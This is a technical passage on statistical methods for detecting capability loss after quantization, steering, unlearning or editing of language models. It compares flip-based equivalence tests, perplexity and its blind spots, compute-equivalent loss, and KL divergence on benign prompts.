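Halving the detectable drop takes four times as many questions, and a higher flip rate also increases the number needed. Singh estimated flip rates from 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, each on one benchmark or part of one. The typical rate was 14% on MMLU but 4.8% on GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. For a 2-point tolerance, MMLU needs 2,164 questions and GPQA needs 749. For a 1-point tolerance, MMLU needs 8,656. With these counts, an undamaged model has an 80% chance of passing the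 one-sided test. Singh presents them as counts for the two-sided equivalence test, but an undamaged model can fail that test at either end, so its chance of passing is about 60%. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 3,000 MMLU questions for a 2-point tolerance.

A safety intervention may flip more answers than compression does. At a 40% flip rate, every figure in the paired column doubles. A researcher can measure the flip rate on a few hundred questions, then work out how many more are needed.

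When the model writes its answers by sampling tokens at random, some of the error comes from that sampling. Averaging several answers to each question reduces that error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that on a test of 164 questions, averaging lowers the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Forced-choice scoring involves no random sampling, so averaging doesn't help there.

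Many published comparisons are too small to show whether a compressed model is damaged or intact. Of the 1,398 comparisons in Singh's collection, which involved models from around 2023, only 4.9% could establish equivalence within 2 points, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and the other 69% showed neither.

### Small losses, and flips without any loss

Kübler and colleagues tested the paired method on quantized versions of several models, using six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They also reran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four ways that should not have changed the model: repeating the same command, using different software, using one graphics processor instead of eight, and using an older type of processor.

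Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped anyway, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and occasionally this changes which token scores highest. In the identical rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were on maths problems, where 6.6% of answers flipped, and four of the six benchmarks had no flips. This fits the idea that small differences build up as a model writes a long answer. It also means that the noise in one benchmark doesn't reliably predict the noise in another. None of the four reruns showed a significant loss.

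Here are five of the quantized models. The 70B results cover 20,282 questions because Kübler and colleagues left out the maths benchmark after a fault in reading the answers put even the original model's score near zero. The intervals are calculated from the counts of losses and gains.

| Modified model | Flip rate | Drop in accuracy | 90% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 8-bit floating-point (FP8) | 8.7% | −0.04 points | −0.35 to 0.26 |
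| 8B, 8-bit attention only | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.48 to 1.10 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 points | 1.37 to 2.10 |
| 70B, 8-bit integer | 4.2% | 0.61 points | 0.37 to 0.84 |
| 70B, 8-bit attention only | 4.2% | 0.29 points | 0.05 to 0.52 |

The 0.79-point drop is highly significant (p = 1.69 × 10⁻⁵). There were 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, a split that would almost never occur if losses and gains were equally likely. A researcher with a 2-point tolerance could still call this model intact, because the whole interval is below 2. The 4-bit model's measured drop is also below 2 points, but the model narrowly misses that tolerance because its interval extends past 2.

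The evidence for the 0.29-point drop is much weaker. Kübler and colleagues combine the benchmarks in three ways and flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. One way is to pool all the flips, another is to use the benchmark with the most convincing drop, and the third is to combine the benchmarks' separate p-values. For this model the p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Using three tests makes a false alarm more likely, and so does testing more than a dozen quantized models, as this study did. The method can plausibly detect a loss of about 0.3 points, but it is not certain that this model had one.

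Pooling can also hide damage confined to one area. An 8B model with 8-bit weights had a pooled p-value of 0.21, but on GPQA it lost 17 answers and gained 4. The second method gave a p-value of 0.014. This could be chance among so many comparisons, but a researcher who expects damage in one subject should test that subject separately, with enough questions to detect it.

To save computing time, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They had the original model answer a large benchmark ten times with some randomness, then removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the benchmark and kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of quantization. The shortcut seems riskier for testing a safety intervention, because a steering vector or an unlearning method might damage answers to the questions the original model was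 most certain about, which this filter removes.

These intervals don't cover randomness in the intervention itself. In a separate experiment, Singh quantized four models repeatedly, each time with a different random sample of calibration text (the text used to set the rounding). On MMLU, accuracy varied between repeats by 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions. A steering vector likewise depends on the examples used to compute it, so a narrow interval for one steered model is weak evidence about the next vector made by the same method.

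### Whether flip rates are still useful

Kübler and colleagues object to Dutta and colleagues' use of flips as a warning sign. Flips also occur when nothing has changed, so there is no natural threshold above which a flip rate indicates damage. Dutta and colleagues remark that changes of 5% or more can be significant. When Kübler and colleagues apply this as a rule, it flags the FP8 model, which lost no accuracy, and passes both 70B models in the table. Those two had almost the same number of flips (847 and 848), but one lost about twice as much accuracy as the other.

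They are right that the flip rate doesn't measure lost accuracy and that no fixed cut-off will make it do so. But it is still evidence that the model has changed. The FP8 model flipped 8.7% of answers, at least three times as many as any of the four reruns, so its behaviour changed by more than ordinary noise. Kübler and colleagues also didn't test whether that model writes worse answers in conversation, where Dutta and colleagues found further damage. It is sensible to compare a model's flip rate with that of a rerun of the original model on the same benchmark, which takes only one extra run.

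### The MMLU check in contrastive activation addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues steered models by adding or subtracting the difference between average activations with and without a behaviour as the model wrote. To check for damage, they gave Llama-2-13B-chat ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with the options reduced to two, and recorded the average probability it assigned to the right answer.

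The unsteered model averaged 0.63, where guessing would give 0.50. Adding the vector for each of seven behaviours changed the average by between −0.04 and +0.02. Subtracting the vector lowered the average for six of the seven, with the lowest result, 0.57, for hallucination. The paper concludes that steering "does not significantly affect MMLU performance", but gives no significance test, standard error or tolerance for this check.

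The score here is a probability rather than right or wrong, so the 3.3-point figure for 570 questions doesn't apply. Miller's general formula applies instead, and it requires the standard deviation of the per-question changes in probability. If that were 0.2, the smallest detectable drop would be about 2.1 points. A probability usually gives a more sensitive test than a right-or-wrong mark, because a shift from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the score even if the answer stays the same.

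The 6-point drop is very probably real. The paper doesn't report the standard deviation, but it would have to exceed about 0.5 for the drop to be due to chance, even after a correction for picking the worst of 14 results. That is implausibly large. It would be like the model switching between certainty in the right answer and certainty in the wrong one on more than a quarter of the questions.

The worst drop is also larger than it looks, because it removed nearly half of the original model's 13-point lead over guessing. But the average can fall when the model becomes less confident without changing its answers, so the drop may not mean lost knowledge. The published averages support "small for most of the vectors" better than "not significant". Panickssery and colleagues could have distinguished lower confidence from wrong answers by also reporting how many answers flipped in each direction.

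### The dispute over persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the model that trait, then removes the vector after training. The added vector is meant to supply the trait so that training doesn't have to change the weights to produce it. In its announcement, Anthropic reported that this caused "little-to-no degradation in model capabilities", as measured by MMLU.

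A reader questioned this because the results for evil appeared to show a steering strength of 1.0 reducing the trait from about 90% to 50% while MMLU accuracy fell from about 58% to 50%. If those readings are right, the fall in accuracy isn't sampling noise. MMLU's validation set, the smaller portion set aside for development, has about 1,500 questions. Even if 30% of answers flipped, the standard error would be 1.4 points, so an 8-point fall would be well over five standard errors.

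The researchers also ran a preliminary experiment on steering during training on harmless data, using correct medical answers. The original model scored 72.4% on MMLU. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 68.8%, but fine-tuning while steering with the evil vector at strength 3.0 left it at 72.3%. This is good evidence that preventative steering need not lower MMLU accuracy. It doesn't explain the fall from 58% to 50%, which came from a different run with a much lower starting score.

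It also matters when the steering took place. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* compares steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct during training, which is preventative steering, with steering the finished model, to stop it from hallucinating more after learning 1,000 new facts. Steering the finished model lowered its MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering preserved it. The original claim of "little-to-no degradation" was only about preventative steering, so the reader's figures contradict it only if they came from preventative steering, in which case the claim was wrong for that model and strength.

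The follow-up says preventative steering "fully preserves" performance but doesn't say how small a loss would have to be to count as preserved. With about 1,500 questions and a 10% flip rate, a loss below roughly 2 points could easily go undetected. A larger benchmark would make smaller losses detectable, but it would not have revealed the main drawback in this experiment, which was that the model learned the new facts less well. Accuracy on those facts, which MMLU doesn't cover, was 93% after ordinary fine-tuning and 79% with just enough preventative steering to bring hallucination back to its original level.

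## Perplexity on fixed text

A multiple-choice question tests a model at one position, so even the full MMLU yields only about 14,000 readings. Perplexity uses every position of an ordinary text, and thirty pages or so provide as many readings as that. The researcher takes a text, runs the model over it under teacher forcing, and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *n* tokens,

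perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

The average inside the exponential is the loss that a model's original training minimises. Here is the calculation for five tokens, with invented probabilities for an original model and a modified one that has become worse at predicting a place name.

| Next token | Original: probability | Original: loss | Modified: probability | Modified: loss |
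|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| left | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| from | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Crewe | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| full stop | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Average loss | | 1.53 | | 1.99 |
| Perplexity | | 4.61 | | 7.31 |

A perplexity of 4.61 means that the original model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.61 equally likely tokens. The modified model's score is much worse because the one token it predicts worse makes up a fifth of the text. In a 1,000-token text, the same drop in one token's probability would raise perplexity only from 4.61 to 4.62.

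The score also depends on how much context each token gets. Long documents may not fit into the model at once, so researchers often use a sliding window. In the version that *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) describes, the model predicts each token from a fixed number of tokens before it. The choice of passages also affects the score. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B had a perplexity of 7.35 on a sample of 40 windows from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 7.90 on the full test set. A quantized version scored 11.0 and 11.8, about 1.5 times the original's perplexity in both cases. A researcher should therefore report the ratio, or the difference in loss, with both models run on the same text in the same way.

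### What perplexity adds to forced choice

Perplexity would expose the badly damaged model in the xylophone example, even though forced-choice scoring marked its answer right. Token probabilities add up to one, so much of the probability that junk tokens gain comes from the tokens that belong in the text. If the probability of every token in a text fell by the same factor as the right letter's did in that example, perplexity would rise 58-fold.

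*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports such a case. An unlearning method called SPUL, used to make two Llama models forget news articles, barely changed the ranking of correct answers but raised perplexity on WikiText to 21 and 23 times its original value. A researcher who looked only at the rankings would have concluded that the method had done nothing.

Like forced choice, perplexity uses teacher forcing, so it can't detect loops or errors that build up as the model writes. In the earlier toy calculation, a 0.5% chance of junk at each token was enough to put junk in most long answers, but it would raise perplexity only from 10 to 10.05.

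### How averaging hides local damage

If an intervention raises the loss on 1% of tokens by 2 nats each and leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss rises by 0.02 nats, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.2. An increase of 2 nats divides a token's probability by 7.4, so a token that had a probability of 0.8 now has 0.11. If the affected tokens are dates, doses and surnames, the model now gets many of them wrong, and the only sign is a 2% rise in perplexity that most readers would overlook.

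A 2% rise in perplexity is usually large enough to distinguish from noise. If the change in loss varied between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, a paired comparison on 100,000 independent tokens could detect a rise of about 0.4%. Tokens from one document are not independent, so the smallest detectable rise would be higher, perhaps 1%. The average doesn't show whether every token became slightly harder to predict or a few became much harder. A researcher can check this by keeping the loss for each token, which the run computes anyway, and counting the tokens whose loss rose by more than 1 nat, or by averaging separately over names and numbers.

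In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied dilution in long documents using LongEval, a test in which the model has to retrieve a number from a long text. Most of the correct answer is a set phrase that any model can predict. Perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, but perplexity on the rest of the answer had almost no relation to it.

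Fang and colleagues find the important tokens in ordinary text by having a capable model predict each token twice, once from everything before it and once from only the last few dozen tokens. They keep a token if the longer context raises its log-probability by more than a set amount and the model predicts it reasonably well with that context. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict in any context. On LongEval, this rule identified the answer tokens with 98.2% accuracy. In a set of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended strongly on distant text.

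LongPPL is the perplexity of the selected tokens alone. Across a range of models, its correlation with scores on a benchmark of long documents was −0.96 (negative because lower perplexity is better), while ordinary perplexity showed almost no correlation. Ordinary perplexity does better on short texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) says that ordinary perplexity predicts performance on short tasks well. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares styles of written reasoning that fit easily into a short context, the rank correlation was 0.82 for ordinary perplexity and about 0.6 for LongPPL. A researcher who weights tokens should choose them to match the suspected damage, because tokens chosen for one ability are the wrong ones for another.

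A long enough text can make an error's effect on the average loss arbitrarily small. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues prove this for copying strings of bits in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026). If a model of the usual transformer design copies some endless string correctly and with near certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly with a loss close to zero. One of their test cases is a long run of 0s that ends in a 1. If the model predicts every 0 with near certainty but gives the final 1 a probability of 0.001, that mistake adds 6.9 nats to the total loss but only 0.007 to the average over 1,000 bits.

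Perplexity also depends on both accuracy and confidence, so a damaged model can score better than the original. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability. If the model is right 85% of the time and its confidence is 0.99, each mistake adds 4.6 nats of loss and its perplexity is 2.01. If an intervention lowers its accuracy to 75% and its confidence to 0.75, its perplexity falls to 1.75. Perplexity can fall when accuracy and confidence both drop only if the original model is overconfident.

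### Which text to use

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues wanted perplexity to estimate how well a model would do on its training data, so they called the choice of text crucial. They drew 10,000 English sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages.

That is a sensible choice for a base model, which has only learned to continue text. But most safety interventions are applied to chat models, which developers have trained further to answer users. Chat models normally receive text with markers that show whose turn it is, and web text has no such markers. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared six base models with their chat versions on economics text. Perplexity agreed well with rankings from Anthropic's Claude for the base models but was unreliable for the chat models.

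Damage to a chat model can even lower its perplexity on web text. Chat training often makes a model slightly worse at predicting web text, because it moves the weights away from values fitted to such text. An intervention that undoes some of the chat training can reverse this effect. Suppose a base model has a perplexity of 8.0 on Wikipedia and its chat version has 9.0. An edit that destroys half the effect of chat training might lower the chat model's perplexity to 8.5, but the model may then follow instructions less well, or continue a user's question instead of answering it.

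To catch this, a researcher can also measure perplexity on answers in the model's own chat format, averaging over only the answer's tokens. The best answers to use are ones sampled from the original model's unaltered probabilities. No other model can predict these better on average, so drifting back towards the base model should raise the loss. (This makes the measure closely related to KL divergence.) The guarantee doesn't hold if the original model always picks its most probable token, because a model that merely became more confident would then score better.

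### The perplexity of what the model writes

Some papers instead use a second model, such as GPT-2, to measure the perplexity of the modified model's answers. A low score then means only that the text was predictable to the second model.

Repetitive text has low perplexity because it is very predictable. Suppose an answer of 400 tokens starts with 20 sensible ones, at a loss of 3 nats each, and then repeats them until it hits the length limit. The second model soon predicts the repeats well, so the loss on each repeated token might be only 0.05 nats. The average loss is then about 0.2 nats per token, and the perplexity is about 1.2. A good answer with a loss of 2.3 nats per token would have a perplexity of about 10. Even without loops, the most probable text isn't the best. Veličković and colleagues cite earlier work by Holtzman and colleagues, in which sampling tokens with some randomness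 produced better text than searching for the most probable continuation, although the sampled text was less probable.

One check for loops is n-gram entropy, which measures how varied the word sequences in a text are. The researcher counts how often each sequence of two or three words occurs, works out its share *f* of the total, and computes −Σ *f* log₂ *f*. A 300-word text that repeats one three-word phrase has only three different word pairs and an entropy of 1.6 bits. If all 299 pairs were different, the entropy would be 8.2 bits. Entropy grows with length, so the researcher should compare texts of the same length.

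N-gram entropy does not detect nonsense that keeps changing. Yang, Sun and colleagues compare two edits to GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019. One edit wrecked the model, leaving it with a perplexity of 6,275 on their reference sentences and an accuracy of 54.6% on PIQA, where guessing would give 50%. The other left it intact, with a perplexity of 68 and an accuracy of 70.8%. On the scale used in model-editing research, the n-gram entropy of the generated text was 612 for the wrecked model and 643 for the intact one, a difference of only 5%, while perplexity differed 92-fold. A second model would probably assign such nonsense a high perplexity, so it is better to use both measures on generated text, although neither would flag a fluent answer containing false facts.

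### Catching a model that one edit has broken

In the same study, Yang, Sun and colleagues argued for perplexity on reference text as a quick test after editing. They used ROME, a method that changes a fact by rewriting one weight matrix, on a dataset of deliberately false facts, applying each edit separately to the original model. Running benchmarks after each of thousands of edits would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 sentences and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. Single edits caused 77 collapses in GPT-2-XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B.

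A standard check in editing research is whether the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same, but this can miss a collapse. The collapsed GPT-2-XL model got a perfect score on this check, while the intact one got zero. Yang, Sun and colleagues suggest that earlier work missed the collapses because it tested only samples of edits or reported averages, which hide a few collapsed models.

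They also made 107 edits in a row to Llama-2-7B. In the table, "hard" facts are those for which a single edit had caused at least one of the three models to collapse. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers. Natural Questions is a benchmark of factual questions without answer options.

| Llama-2-7B after 107 edits | Perplexity | PIQA | MMLU, four subjects | Natural Questions |
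|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 37.3 | 78.5% | 36.9% | 18.6% |
| ROME, ordinary facts | 37.5 | 78.0% | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT, ordinary facts | 99.8 | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% |
| MEMIT, hard facts | 68,500 | 52.6% | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Guessing | – | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

Perplexity ranks the models correctly, and the last edited model is plainly ruined. But the threshold of 1,000 is far too lenient to show that a model is intact. After MEMIT edited the ordinary facts, perplexity was a tenth of the threshold, yet the model had lost nearly all of its ability to answer Natural Questions. Yang, Sun and colleagues recommend perplexity for spotting drastic changes, not for precise comparisons between models.

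Newer work on unlearning gives some support for using perplexity to detect smaller changes. *PreUnlearn* (2026) used gradient ascent to unlearn material from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then measured the side effects on three groups of Wikipedia passages. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions written from those passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points, and the groups with larger accuracy losses also had larger increases in perplexity. *PreUnlearn* tested this relationship on only one model and one unlearning method, and it warns that perplexity alone does not establish a loss of knowledge.

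### Lost facts behind a small rise

The best-known evidence against relying on perplexity comes from pruning. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) set a growing share of the weights to zero in Vicuna, a family of early open chat models. With the better pruning methods, perplexity changed little until they had removed about half of the weights. But accuracy on factual questions answered from memory fell by more than their 5% tolerance once they had removed 30–35%. The models still wrote fluent answers but got the facts wrong. When the prompt included documents that contained the answer, models with half of their weights removed still did well, which suggests that pruning mainly damaged stored knowledge.

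These findings are compatible with the editing results. The collapsed models had perplexities dozens or thousands of times higher than the originals, while the pruned models lost facts before their perplexity rose much. Sathyanarayanan and Xu studied the range in between by storing the activations of four models in four bits. When two settings of the same model were compared, the one with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy on questions answered from memory in 33 of 34 pairs. Yet at the best-tuned settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% while that accuracy fell by 10–23% of its original value. When a short passage in the prompt contained the answer, accuracy fell by at most 6%.

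Most of the lost facts were rare. The quantized models were six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other models knew as one that all of them knew. Perplexity dilutes these losses too, because rare facts account for few of the tokens in ordinary text. Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that perplexity ranks the damage correctly but is wrong about its size. The claim about size is a little strong, since a 10% rise in perplexity needn't correspond to a 10% fall in accuracy. But a 6% rise, even if it seems negligible, doesn't show that the model's knowledge is intact.

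A given rise in perplexity does not correspond to a fixed amount of damage. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested small quantized models that could still write rare words but could no longer define them. Perplexity generally rose with the damage and clearly identified the unusable models. But for the same loss of rare words, the rise in perplexity could differ about twofold, so a user could not rely on a perplexity threshold to detect when a model had lost the definitions.

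Even the ranking may be less reliable for safety interventions. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that it holds only while the error behaves like random noise. Developers usually rotate the activations before rounding them, which spreads extreme values over many others. Without rotation, one extreme value makes the rounding so coarse that most other values become zero, which deletes part of the signal. On Qwen3-1.7B, the score on factual questions fell 11 points more without rotation than with it, though the losses on WikiText differed by only 0.05 nats. Steering methods that remove a direction from the activations also delete part of the signal, so the result of 33 out of 34 may not apply to them.

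### Loss expressed as training compute

A rise of 0.02 nats means little to most readers. One way to interpret it is to ask how much less training would have produced an equally large loss. As developers spend more compute *C* on training, the loss *L* tends to follow a scaling law,

*L* = *E* + *a* / *C*ᵇ,

where *E* is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to a family of models. If an intervention raises the loss by Δ, the damaged model matches one trained with this share of the original compute:

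((*L* − *E*) / (*L* + Δ − *E*))^(1/*b*).

With realistic round numbers, such as a loss of 1.95, a floor of 1.70 and *b* = 0.15, a rise of 0.02 in the loss gives (0.25 / 0.27)^6.67, or about 0.60. The 2% rise in perplexity from the dilution example is therefore equivalent to losing about 40% of the training compute, and a 6% rise to losing about three quarters.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope to interpret. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. By an older measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero, the autoencoder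 preserved 98.2% of the performance. That figure looks close to perfect only because zeroing the activations is so destructive.

A given rise in loss is equivalent to losing more compute when the model is closer to the floor. If the loss in the example had been 2.20 instead of 1.95, a rise of 0.02 would have been equivalent to losing 23% of the compute, not 40%. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares two model designs and gets the same compute ratio at every loss because it assumes that both designs follow scaling laws with the same floor and exponents. There is no reason to expect this to hold for an intervention on a finished model.

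The conversion has the same weaknesses as perplexity. A model that has lost its rare facts can have the same average loss as an undamaged model trained with less compute, but quite different abilities. The conversion also requires a scaling law fitted on comparable text, which researchers working with an open model often don't have. They can instead measure smaller models from the same family on the same text. For example, readers would find it easier to judge that steering raised an 8-billion-parameter model's loss to that of the 4-billion-parameter version than to judge a perplexity of 10.2.

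## Measuring KL divergence on benign prompts

Perplexity uses only the probability a model gave to the token that came next. KL divergence compares the original and modified models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so it needs no right answer, and researchers don't have to guess which behaviour an intervention has disturbed. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that researchers usually check steering on a few hand-picked metrics. It measured side effects across 67 behaviours in three models and found that the similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of how steering one behaviour affected another, so comparing vectors is a poor substitute for running the model.

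Suppose that at some position the original model gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the modified model gives it *q*(*v*). The KL divergence at that position is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. For a text with *T* positions, the researcher averages:

mean KL = (KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T) / *T*.

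Here is the calculation for one position and an invented vocabulary of three tokens.

| Next token | Original, *p* | Modified, *q* | ln(*p*/*q*) | *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.109 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| cocoa | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | −0.069 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | | 0.040 |

The term for cocoa is negative because the modified model gives it more probability, but the sum can't be negative.

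### Which model supplies the weights

The usual formula, KL(*p* ‖ *q*), weights each token by the original model's probability. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses this direction because it studies how far compression disturbs the original model's decisions. The reverse, KL(*q* ‖ *p*), weights each token by the modified model's probability and emphasizes different kinds of damage.

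Suppose the original model gives a junk token a probability of one in a million, and an intervention raises it to 1%, scaling down all other tokens to compensate. KL in the usual direction is 0.010 nats, and in the reverse direction it is 0.082. If the intervention instead cuts a sensible token from 1% to one in a million, the two values swap. The usual direction is therefore more sensitive to tokens the model has lost, and the reverse to tokens it has gained. Damaged models often produce junk, so the reverse direction is worth computing as well.

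Reverse KL is naturally measured on text that the modified model has written. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses a similar measure. It takes an unsteered model, prompted to behave as desired, and compares that model's loss on the steered model's answers with its loss on its own answers. Computing the reverse KL would require subtracting the steered model's loss on the steered answers from the unsteered model's loss on them. Without that step, very predictable text, such as a loop, can score well.

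### The link to perplexity

When token *v* comes next, the modified model's loss exceeds the original's by ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)). If the text is sampled from the original model, *v* comes next with probability *p*(*v*), so the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence. In the example, the expected loss rises from 0.898 to 0.938 nats, a difference of 0.040.

On other text, the modified model can have a lower loss than the original. If tea, coffee and cocoa occur with the frequencies the modified model predicts (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), the original's expected loss is 1.077 nats and the modified model's is 1.030. The loss falls by 0.047 nats, although the KL between the models is still 0.040. Text written by people follows neither model exactly, so its perplexity can move either way. In the earlier example, an edit that undid half of a chat model's training lowered perplexity on Wikipedia, but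 it would raise the KL from the original chat model.

### Does random noise leave perplexity unchanged?

Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting KL alongside perplexity, partly because perplexity can miss noise. They argue that if quantization adds symmetric noise to the log-probabilities, the gains and losses cancel in the average, so perplexity stays the same however large the noise is. They tested this by adding Gaussian noise to Llama-2-13B-chat's log-probabilities. With standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5, KL rose to 0.20, 1.86 and 5.67 nats, but perplexity stayed at 5.70. With a standard deviation of 5, the model's top-ranked token matched the next token of a Wikipedia text only 21.5% of the time, down from 61.3% without noise.

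The argument fails once the probabilities have to add up to one. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and then rescales the results into probabilities. Suppose each logit receives independent noise ε(*v*) with mean zero and variance *s*². After rescaling, the loss on token *v* changes by

−ε(*v*) + ln Σ *p*(*u*) exp(ε(*u*)).

The first term averages out to zero. For small noise, the second is roughly the mean of ε plus half its variance, both weighted by *p*. That mean also averages out to zero, but the variance doesn't, and the expected change in loss is about

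*s*²(1 − Σ *p*(*v*)²) / 2.

This holds for any next token, as long as the noise is unrelated to the text. KL is the average of these changes weighted by *p*, so it has the same expected value.

By this reasoning, if both measures came from the same text, noise that produces a KL of 0.20 should have raised perplexity from 5.70 to about 7.0, and the strongest noise to about 1,650. Dutta and colleagues probably computed perplexity from the noisy log-probabilities without rescaling them.

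Measurements of real quantized models fit the corrected version. *Perplexity*, the documentation for a tool in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running quantized models, compares quantized versions of Llama 3 8B with the 16-bit original on WikiText-2. The rise in loss below is the logarithm of the reported perplexity ratio.

| Version | Rise in loss (nats) | Mean KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.0004 ± 0.0002 | 0.00136 ± 0.00001 |
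| 6-bit | 0.0035 ± 0.0003 | 0.00545 ± 0.00004 |
| 4-bit | 0.028 ± 0.001 | 0.0313 ± 0.0002 |
| 2-bit | 0.448 ± 0.003 | 0.445 ± 0.002 |

The two columns need not agree because people wrote this text, but they nearly do at 4 and 2 bits, so perplexity detects this kind of damage. There is less reason to expect agreement for steering, which shifts the logits in a chosen direction rather than at random.

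### How many tokens each measure needs

KL is still much more precise than loss. Suppose every position has the probabilities in the drinks example and the logit noise has *s* = 0.1. The expected rise in loss and the expected KL are both 0.0027 nats, equivalent to a 0.3% rise in perplexity. The change in loss on a single token has a standard deviation of about 0.073 nats, 27 times the expected rise. KL at a position already averages over every token that could have come next, so its standard deviation is only about 0.003 nats.

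Measuring the average rise in loss with a standard error of 10% would take about 74,000 tokens, while measuring the average KL divergence with the same relative error would take about 130. Detecting that the loss has risen at all, with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, would take about 4,600 tokens.

Real text is less uniform than this, but KL still needs far fewer tokens than the loss. The errors that llama.cpp reports for the 6-bit version, measured over about 140,000 tokens, imply that a 10% standard error would take roughly 100,000 tokens for the loss and 600 for KL. These counts treat tokens as independent, so in practice a researcher should average within each response first and then compute the standard error across prompts.

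*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that replacing the sampled token's log-ratio with its exact average over the vocabulary keeps the estimate unbiased and never increases its variance.

KL divergence also detects changes that cancel out in the average loss. If steering makes a model more formal, the model may predict half the tokens in a text better and half worse, leaving the average loss unchanged. The KL divergence is positive for both halves, so the changes add up instead of canceling.

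### Running the measurement

The researcher starts with ordinary prompts on which the intervention should change nothing, and generates a response to each with the original model. The researcher then runs the original and modified models on the same prompts and responses with teacher forcing, and computes the KL divergence between their predictions at each position in the response. Any steering has to act on the same tokens as in normal use. For example, steering that normally affects only the response shouldn't affect the prompt here.

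Ideally, the original model samples its responses from its unaltered probabilities. The per-token KLs along a response then add up, on average, to the KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Felicio had the original models pick the most probable token at each step, which is easier to reproduce but covers only one possible response per prompt. Base models tended to loop when generating this way, so Felicio used existing text for them.

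With teacher forcing, KL divergence can miss the same damage that perplexity misses. In the earlier toy calculation, the mean KL would be about 0.005 nats even though most long answers contained junk.

### Which positions to measure

Some researchers measure KL at only one position, the last prompt token. The model's output there is its prediction of the first response token, so "KL at the last prompt token" and "KL on the first response token" can mean the same measurement.

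The prompt has to include everything up to the point where the model's answer begins. If the researcher stops at the last word of the user's message, the next tokens in a chat format are formatting markers. Both models predict those with near certainty, so KL will be close to zero whatever the damage. Reading the output *at* the first response token is also a mistake, because that output predicts the second token, when the original model's first token is already in the context.

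Measuring KL divergence only on the first response token takes little compute, and the prediction of that token often shows whether the model is about to answer or refuse. This measurement misses damage that appears later in the response, such as lost facts or errors in a calculation. If steering acts only on tokens the model has already written, the first prediction is made before steering starts, so its KL is exactly zero.

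Averaging KL over all response tokens includes damage that appears later in the response, but it can hide a change at the start. Suppose an intervention makes the model refuse half the time on a harmless prompt that the original always answers. The KL on the first token is about 0.69 nats. Once the original's opening words are in the context, the modified model may continue just as the original would. Over a response of 400 tokens, the average is then about 0.0017 nats, close to the value for 8-bit quantization in the table above. Researchers should therefore report the KL on the first token separately from the average.

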